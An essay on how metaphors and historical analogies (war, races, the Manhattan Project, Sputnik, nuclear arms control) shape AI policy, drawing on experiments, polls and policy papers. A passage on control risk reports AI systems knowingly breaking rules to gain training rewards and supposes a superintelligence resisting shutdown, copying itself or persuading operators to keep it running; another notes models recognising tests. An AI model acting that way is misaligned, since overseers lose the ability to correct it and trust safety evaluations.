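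The belief that metaphors are powerful comes partly from scholars who analyse political texts rather than test readers' responses. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that these scholars typically reported strong effects, while experimenters reported weaker ones. But the text analysts also studied more negative and extreme metaphors, taken from real politics, so the milder metaphors in the experiments may explain part of the difference.

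### Metaphors that backfire

Stronger language can also make a speaker less persuasive. Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn (2021), in *When figurative frames decrease political persuasion*, tested the rhetoric of right-wing politicians who oppose immigration. In two experiments, with 411 and 407 participants, some people read statements containing metaphor, exaggeration or both, and others read plainer versions. Voters generally found the figurative statements more intense and emotive, which made the statements less persuasive. Supporters of right-wing populist parties responded much the same to either version. Campaigners who call AI a doomsday machine likewise risk putting off people they might have persuaded, without gaining anything among those who already agree.

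A metaphor can also encourage the wrong response. In 2015 the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported that warlike metaphors for cancer weakened people's intentions to take some preventive measures. A likely reason is that war brings attack to mind, while preventing cancer often means giving things up, such as cigarettes. Ahrens and colleagues cite later work by Hauser and Schwarz that links war metaphors for illness to fatalism, though other researchers have linked such metaphors to a more positive view of patients.

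This kind of failure happens because the action the metaphor suggests differs from the action the problem requires, regardless of how vivid or memorable the metaphor is. The same can happen with AI. If the remedy is to hold back from building a dangerous system, a comparison that makes people want to fight an enemy may make them more eager to build it.

### War and race against climate change

War metaphors work better in some settings. For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had people read a brief article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The Conversation reports that 3,000 Americans took part online. One version of the article described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third referred only to the issue of climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk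 than those who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and resources. Responses to the plain version tended to fall between the two, so the race metaphor, if it had any effect, made people slightly less concerned than no metaphor.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the "AI race". Everybody is on the same side in a race against climate change, but in the AI race countries and companies compete with one another, and losing means that a rival gets there first. The two races also have different culprits and remedies.

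*The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) measured Americans' feelings and climate attitudes before and after they read about climate change. War metaphors made both Democrats and Republicans more anxious, and the increase was largest among Republicans, according to Lancaster University's summary of the study. But Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become more willing to act. An audience's fear is therefore poor evidence that it has been persuaded, especially when it distrusts the remedy.

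### When the audience hears the other side

Most of these experiments gave each person a single message and asked for a response straight away, but in public life people hear rival accounts. Someone who hears that AI is like the atomic bomb may later hear a *counter-frame*, a rival presentation of the same issue, such as a comparison of AI to electricity.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames. The medium average is consistent with the smaller figures for metaphor, because frames can also work by raising different considerations. For example, one article on a protest might discuss free speech while another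 discusses public safety.

Opponents will usually answer a campaigner's comparison, so it is likely to move opinion less than an experiment with only one message suggests. It may still be worth making, because a shift of 2 or 3 people in 100 can decide a close vote, though it will not turn a hostile audience into a friendly one.

Facts about a policy's consequences can change opinion far more than wording can. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on subjects such as pensions and welfare, found clear framing effects in about 30 percent of studies, none in 9 percent, and mostly mixed results in the rest. In one study, a message stressing the need for pension reform reduced opposition to a higher retirement age from 38 to 33 percent. In another, 70 percent of respondents changed their initial opinion of a universal basic income after learning its likely effects on poverty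 and their own household's income. A speaker with ten minutes to talk about AI would probably do best to spend the first on the comparison and the other nine on what could happen to the audience and how.

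## The Manhattan Project and Sputnik as arguments for racing

A comparison that barely moves the public can still matter if it persuades a few officials. In Washington, people who want AI built faster have relied on two episodes from the twentieth century. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and its launch by the Soviet Union in October 1957 shocked Americans who had assumed they were ahead. Both comparisons support much the same argument:

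1. The first country to build the most powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. A hostile rival is close behind, or already in front.
3. Private companies will not get there fast enough, or will not keep the technology from spies.
4. The government should therefore back a sprint.

The Manhattan Project analogy implies a policy of secrecy and a single chain of command, while the Sputnik analogy implies open spending on schools, laboratories and new agencies. The goal of the race is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

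### From a sales pitch to an executive order

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that one of the officials eventually decided this was only a sales pitch.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of months could decide a war, and that leaving superintelligence to a start-up was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions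 on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, found that by May 2026 most of the technical ones were holding up, but the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not spent trillions, though some of his deadlines have yet to pass.

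In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (2024 report, p. 171). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage as evidence that the narrative of an AI race has taken hold.

Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is loose, because the Soviet Union had done something nobody had done before, whereas DeepSeek had matched what an American company had released months earlier, and let anyone download the result. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's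 executive order on AI. The US government had responded to the original Sputnik very differently, by creating agencies and spending money.

Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025 in an executive order, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which declared a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order has little in common with Aschenbrenner's plan. It tells the Department of Energy to combine government computers and scientific data into a platform on which AI can help test hypotheses and run experiments in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. It does not mention AGI, and it depends on funding from Congress. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials also likened its scale to the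 Apollo Moon programme. ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion by July 2026. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

Both comparisons stayed in use through 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) described the panic as a Sputnik moment for open models, which anyone can download. It argued against a crackdown because banning Chinese models would handicap American researchers while everyone else kept using them. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August for measures that "accelerate American innovation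 and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The races of the 1940s and 1950s

Aschenbrenner describes the early history of the bomb as one of officials acting late. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern with AI. The later history of the bomb supports his argument less.

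American scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. But in June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who concluded that no bomb would be ready in time for the war. German work stayed small, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Fermi's team did in Chicago in December 1942. So for most of the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb for the war.

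In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project that winter because its purpose had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists tested the first bomb in July. The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable, but the project continued after the reason for it disappeared. Anyone who proposes an AI Manhattan Project should therefore be able to explain what evidence about China would be reason to stop it.

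The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered later, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a 2022 study of the bomb's development. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. The first Soviet bomb closely copied it, and its test in August 1949 ended the American monopoly after four years.

Aschenbrenner's best argument for government control is that start-ups can't keep Chinese spies out. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and vetted staff, and it still leaked. A leak might do more damage with AI. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

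The American response to Sputnik had better results. In 1958 the United States founded its space agency, NASA, and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress passed a law funding science and language teaching. In 1969 American astronauts landed on the Moon. But alarm over Sputnik also fed claims that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, a "missile gap" on which John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

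The Manhattan Project and Sputnik may appeal partly because listeners know how both stories end. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually pick stories with a comforting ending that they leave unstated. For the nuclear arms race, that ending is that governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

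### Where AI does not fit

The government commissioned and owned the atomic bomb and was its only customer, whereas AI came from private companies. In the Chinese-language Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), Tooze traces AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms, and argues that invoking Los Alamos gives a sanitised picture of the danger. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than twice what government agencies had committed to the Genesis Mission. A government that wanted to race would therefore have to subsidise, direct or take over an industry that is already racing for its own reasons.

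AI is also a general-purpose technology. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that these grew once the military emergency had passed. But nuclear bombs were built before nuclear power stations, whereas people already use AI for homework, software and customer service. A secret national defence project would have to separate its military work on AI from products that companies already sell.

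The AI race also has no agreed finish line, whereas the Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb and Kennedy's target was a man on the Moon before 1970. Transformer describes two incompatible goals in Washington. Key officials under President Biden wanted to reach AGI before China and restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China down. Under Trump, Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers pursuing other goals. In Transformer, Chan lists these as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

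The most disputed part of the comparison is whether China is running the same race. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. This is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because the Manhattan Project did not appear in any public plan either, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which is better evidence, because a serious state-led attempt would require pooling it and that would be hard to hide.

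The largest mismatch between these examples and AI is in who controls the technology. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, but a superintelligence might have aims of its own, so the country that builds one first could lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues separate this danger from two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and stumbling into war. They note that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules in pursuit of the rewards used to train them. If a superintelligence did the same, it would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it running. The first step of the racing argument assumes that whoever builds the system will also control it, and neither the Manhattan Project nor Sputnik gives any reason to expect that.

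### Why some people would race anyway

The case for racing can be made without the historical comparisons. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes his argument but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The race is also close. A specialist quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

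A lead may also improve safety. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage, and a careful leading country could spend some of that time making its systems trustworthy. Aschenbrenner adds that somebody will control superintelligence, and that elected governments, with courts and a constitution, are a better choice than a chief executive. People who distrust the companies, including many who want strict regulation, could agree with him.

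The argument's weak point is its claim that the leader would slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months over worrying safety results, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He offers the scene as a reason to have a government in charge, but it also shows how quickly the leader's extra time could disappear. A closer rival gives the leader more reason to hurry and less time to spend on safety.

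Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race would also encourage armies to automate decisions, and it would leave both sides unsure who was stronger, which would make miscalculation in a crisis over Taiwan more likely. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that winning might not be decisive because countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

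They conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States should improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. This advice depends on reading China correctly, because restraint could cost the United States its lead if China is in fact racing. But if they are right, declaring a race could create the rival the United States meant to beat. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai gave some sign of this, saying that the opening line of America's new AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

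### The race as a reason not to regulate

Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm funded a website that warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, and used competition with China to argue for policies ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

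The Manhattan Project was among the most tightly controlled enterprises in American history, yet speakers now cite the race to build the bomb as a reason for fewer controls on AI. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that choosing such a story is itself a form of governance, because it determines what the rules cover.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure, leaving aside whether "race" is a fair description. He argues that it would do so only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and moving faster brings more security than the lost oversight would have provided.

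He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so he thinks it foolish to give up lasting safeguards for a brief lead. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that abandoning oversight would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. His point about short leads is strong for ordinary competition, but it does not answer someone who expects a sudden leap and thinks a lead of a few months is enough. His case that regulation costs little draws partly on research into environmental rules, so it is also an argument by analogy. But his framework rightly expects a lobbyist who says a safety test will hand the lead to China to say how many months the test takes.

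The race story could be true even though companies profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the story sincerely believe it, and traces part of its influence to people worried about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on such risks, funded research groups and congressional fellowships that helped shape Biden's policy towards China. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder. Different people have used race language to argue for more or less government control.

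### How talk of war may lead to China

In a 2024 talk, *International AI Narratives Research*, the Cambridge researcher Daniel Stone compared the metaphors that different groups use for AI. He drew on 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States, many of them from committee hearings. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a race, while civil servants described it as a journey. Advocates and academics often used war metaphors but mixed in many others, and political leaders used metaphors of building, journeys and war.

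Race language implies a prize that everybody is supposed to want and a champion whom the public cheers on. A race can have rules, but they govern how people run, not whether they should. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) gives the example of Amodei telling senators that testing should happen "at regular checkpoints" as companies race to be first. War language implies an enemy and an idea of what victory would look like. Stone acknowledges that war language can unite people behind urgent action and that race language can encourage fair play as well as haste.

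Stone argues that campaigners who call for a fight against dangerous AI may end up recruiting supporters for the companies they criticise. These campaigners talk of war but don't agree on the enemy. Some blame technology companies, which most people distrust but don't think evil enough to fight. Others blame AI itself, which Stone thinks people familiar with chatbots find less and less convincing as a villain. So the public settles on a hostile country, usually China, and industry's offer of a champion then looks like the answer.

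This last step is Stone's interpretation. He did not show people war language and measure whom they blamed, and his sample of "the public" consisted of social media comments on official proceedings. The sorting is also uncertain. *Narrative Frames*, a page from Stone's consultancy, Diffusion, describes what is presumably the same material as 862 passages in 248,293 words. It reports an agreement score of 0.65 between the people sorting them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Methodologists usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Researchers tested arms-race language on Americans in 2019, but Stone's claim about the enemy needs its own experiment. Until then, campaigners lose little by following his advice to name the culprit and describe what success would look like.

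### What people say when pollsters ask

If Stone is right, the public should want to win the race. Whether polls support that depends largely on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND took this as broad agreement with the White House. But the question did not mention any downside, and few people object to their country leading at something useful. The answers also reflected feelings about China. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead.

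Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered labelled answers instead of a ten-point scale, and its respondents sound less enthusiastic. Of 3,488 adults, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important (54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats), and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. More people thought China was ahead in AI (36 percent) than thought the United States was (12 percent), and a third were unsure. If believing their country was behind were enough to make people want to race, more of them should have rated American leadership as highly important.

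Support for leadership weakens further when voters must weigh it against safety rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in which most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. On those terms, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Yet in a 2025 poll by the same firm, most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. People want both, so the results depend on whether a poll makes them choose.

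Wording can tilt a question towards caution as well. In 2024 TIME published a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development. In it, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The question said the careful approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so that option combined safety with national security, while the alternative offered only speed.

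| Poll | What the question set against US leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists | 75 percent of each party chose care |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Nothing | 72 percent rated leadership 6 or more out of 10 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | A majority chose the rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Nothing | 43 percent called leadership extremely or very important |

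Politicians on opposite sides could truthfully cite the RAND poll to support a sprint and the Change Research poll to support strict rules. Anyone quoting either number should include the question that was asked.

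## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

People who want to slow AI down can also draw on the history of the bomb. Since 1945 governments have inspected, licensed, rationed and counted nuclear technology, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that policymakers can hope for only a fraction of that success with AI.

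Hatz sorts the 43 works in the review by the problem they address: how to handle a transformative technology in its first years, how rival powers can live with it, which international institutions could control it, and how a country can regulate its own industry for safety. Each problem has its own nuclear precedents, and one precedent's poor fit with AI is little evidence about the others.

### The plan that failed

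The first and boldest proposal came in March 1946, when an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee doubted that inspectors could tell whether a national plant was making reactor fuel or material for bombs. If countries were banned from running such plants, inspectors would only have to find one to prove a violation.

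That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first. On 1 July, while the talks were under way, the Americans tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The Security Council never approved the Baruch Plan.

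Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode in 2021 for its lessons about AI. According to Hatz, they blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also think 1944 to 1951 was an unusual period, because influential people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study is also in the review, stress fairness. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the researchers expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

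Amodei's current programme runs into this difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks democratic governments to try to coordinate the pace of AI with authoritarian ones, while taking the verification problem seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the United States should keep its export controls during this effort, so that an authoritarian state does not build powerful AI first. Americans had a similar worry about Stalin in 1946, and it did not make their arms control plan easier for him to accept.

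### Why the 1968 treaty did better

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could expect help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s; nine have it today.

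Boudreaux and colleagues explain the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by its timing. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and neither would gain from more countries getting nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would need a similar basis, and they think one is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would look like. Emery-Xu and colleagues have sketched an "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits. Hatz points out that such clubs risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, which is also a long-standing complaint about the NPT.

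New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026, which complicates citing arms control as a success. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno responded that any new agreement must cover all of Russia's weapons and China's growing arsenal (Center for Global Security Research, 2026). The Quincy Institute, which credits cooperation between the superpowers with decades of nuclear security, sees no replacements coming.

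### Inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place. They know that about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, could be enough for a bomb.

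In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever backed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an agency would share the IAEA's weaknesses. The IAEA can report violations but relies on the Security Council to act on them. In the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while the government secretly worked on a bomb. North Korea expelled inspectors before testing a bomb in 2006.

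An AI inspector would also have to decide what to count. Software has no physical quantity to measure, and a new version can be released before officials have discussed the old one. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz reviews, thinks the difficulty of verifying AI agreements could fall to about that of nuclear verification if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. Chips are physical, and training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them in buildings that are hard to hide. But inspectors who found the building would still have to determine what the chips were computing.

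The IAEA also deals with governments, while companies make most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from companies worldwide in 2023 and two from governments. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that organisations like the UN are often badly suited, and often strongly opposed, to direct participation by private companies. Klyman and Piliero find a partial answer in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

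### Licences

Altman has also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Commercial reactors need a licence from the NRC, and applicants must show that the plant is safe. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, work out which combinations of failures would damage the core, and add up the probabilities. Under the NRC's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face.

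Akash Wasil and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, want AI developers to carry the same burden, which they call "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance. Regulators could adopt that rule now, but they could not calculate the risks the same way, because nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network. A licence for AI would have to rest on expert judgement and tests, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

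Hatz nevertheless finds this part of the literature the most optimistic, perhaps because a country can license its own companies without a rival's permission. Other researchers draw on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator pay for an accident, caps the total and requires insurance. The comparison is a political liability, though. American companies started building very few reactors after the 1970s. Cost and public fear were major reasons, but people who blame the regulator will see "an NRC for AI" as a plan to stifle the AI industry.

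### Chips in place of uranium

Non-proliferation works largely by controlling *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium without which nobody can make a nuclear bomb. Sastry and colleagues (2024) propose governing advanced chips in a similar way, and Hatz reports their own warnings about where the likeness stops. The mapping looks like this:

| Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Verdict |
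|---|---|---|
| Few countries can produce it | Few companies can produce them | Matching |
| Experts know roughly how much makes a bomb | Nobody knows how much computing makes a dangerous model | Not matching |
| It gives off radiation that instruments can detect | They give off heat, like any other computer | Not matching |
| Reactor fuel is far too weak for a bomb | The same chip can train a medical model or a hacking tool | Not matching |
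| Material for one bomb makes one bomb | One trained model can run in any number of copies | Not matching |

Controlling supply at its source depends mainly on the first row, so the mismatches in the other four don't rule it out. They do show where it would fail. Uranium for power stations usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and bomb material around 90 percent, so an inspector can detect a country enriching beyond civilian levels. AI has no comparable threshold. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They add that developers release models one generation behind the best for anyone to download, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Chip controls can therefore delay a dangerous model but cannot recall one after its release.

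### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a policy that initially needs no inspectors. It adapts *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower gained by striking first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no government would try. Rivals might bribe insiders, corrupt a training run, hack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

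Deterrence by sabotage requires different knowledge from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, and radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. A laboratory that discovers a better training method gives off no signal, so governments could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

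Past sabotage of bomb programmes is probably a better guide. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which seems to have delayed Iran's programme for a while, though Iran installed more.

Deterrence theory does not lead to a single AI policy either. Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. This is meant to protect the data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors need to be vulnerable. MAIM does have an advantage, since if it worked, it would give the leading country a reason to want an agreement. The superpowers had such a reason by 1968 but not in 1946.

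### Whether the match has to be close

Critics also object to using arms control as a model for AI at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, finds a "category error" in the AI policies that Washington and Beijing published in July 2025. It argues that both treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, when AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over computing power, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting AI systems but a weaker one to counting chips, because chips are one of those inputs. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. The alternatives it proposes include an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

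Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. When they negotiated over nuclear weapons, Hiroshima had left no doubt about what the bomb did. Several writers Hatz reviews regard this disagreement as a serious obstacle to an international agency.

Despite such differences, Hatz defends the comparison as useful for more than learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Nuclear history also gives strategists a vocabulary, including deterrence, which Hendrycks and his co-authors reworked. It shows what to avoid, such as a treaty that locks in one side's lead. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Because respectable officials once proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, an international monopoly on computing power is harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

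Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, yet they recommend that America and China share safety technology, as the Americans did with the Soviet Union over *permissive action links*, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Jeffrey Ding, in Hatz's review, explains that the more complex a technology is, the more each side has to reveal to share it, and the more trust sharing requires. The locks are fairly simple, but sharing a method for making an AI system obey its owner might reveal a good deal about how the owner built it.

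Hatz's claim applies better to researchers than to speakers. A scholar can explain at length where the comparison fails, while an audience that hears "an IAEA for AI" will probably take it as a promise that such an agency would work. The sample also leans towards people who find the comparison worthwhile, because Hatz excluded works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. A precedent for considering a policy is also not evidence that the policy works. For example, governments considered the Baruch Plan but then dropped it.

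Nuclear arms control applies to AI directly, rather than by analogy, when AI is used in nuclear weapons systems. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) lists seven principles from a conference on AI in nuclear and biological security. One is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control.

### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

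A prominent recent dispute over the comparison concerns chip sales. Around the turn of 2026, President Trump cleared Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 20 January, Amodei told an interviewer at Davos that selling the chips was crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). TechRadar reports a longer version of the analogy, in which the weapons seller also brags that Boeing made the casings.

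In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Supporters of the chip sales share Sacks's idea that America wins if the world runs on its technology. Amodei thinks this counts a dangerous sale as a victory because of who made the parts. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China is still behind in making them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January.

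In mid-April (Miessler, 2026, *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the Boeing line to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang replied. Patel then offered enriched uranium as a comparison, since it has good and bad uses and, he said, Americans don't want to send it abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and later said, "We're not enriched uranium." Nvidia sells a chip, he went on, and the Chinese can make chips themselves. Speaking to a Stanford class, he called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports him saying that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his children, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

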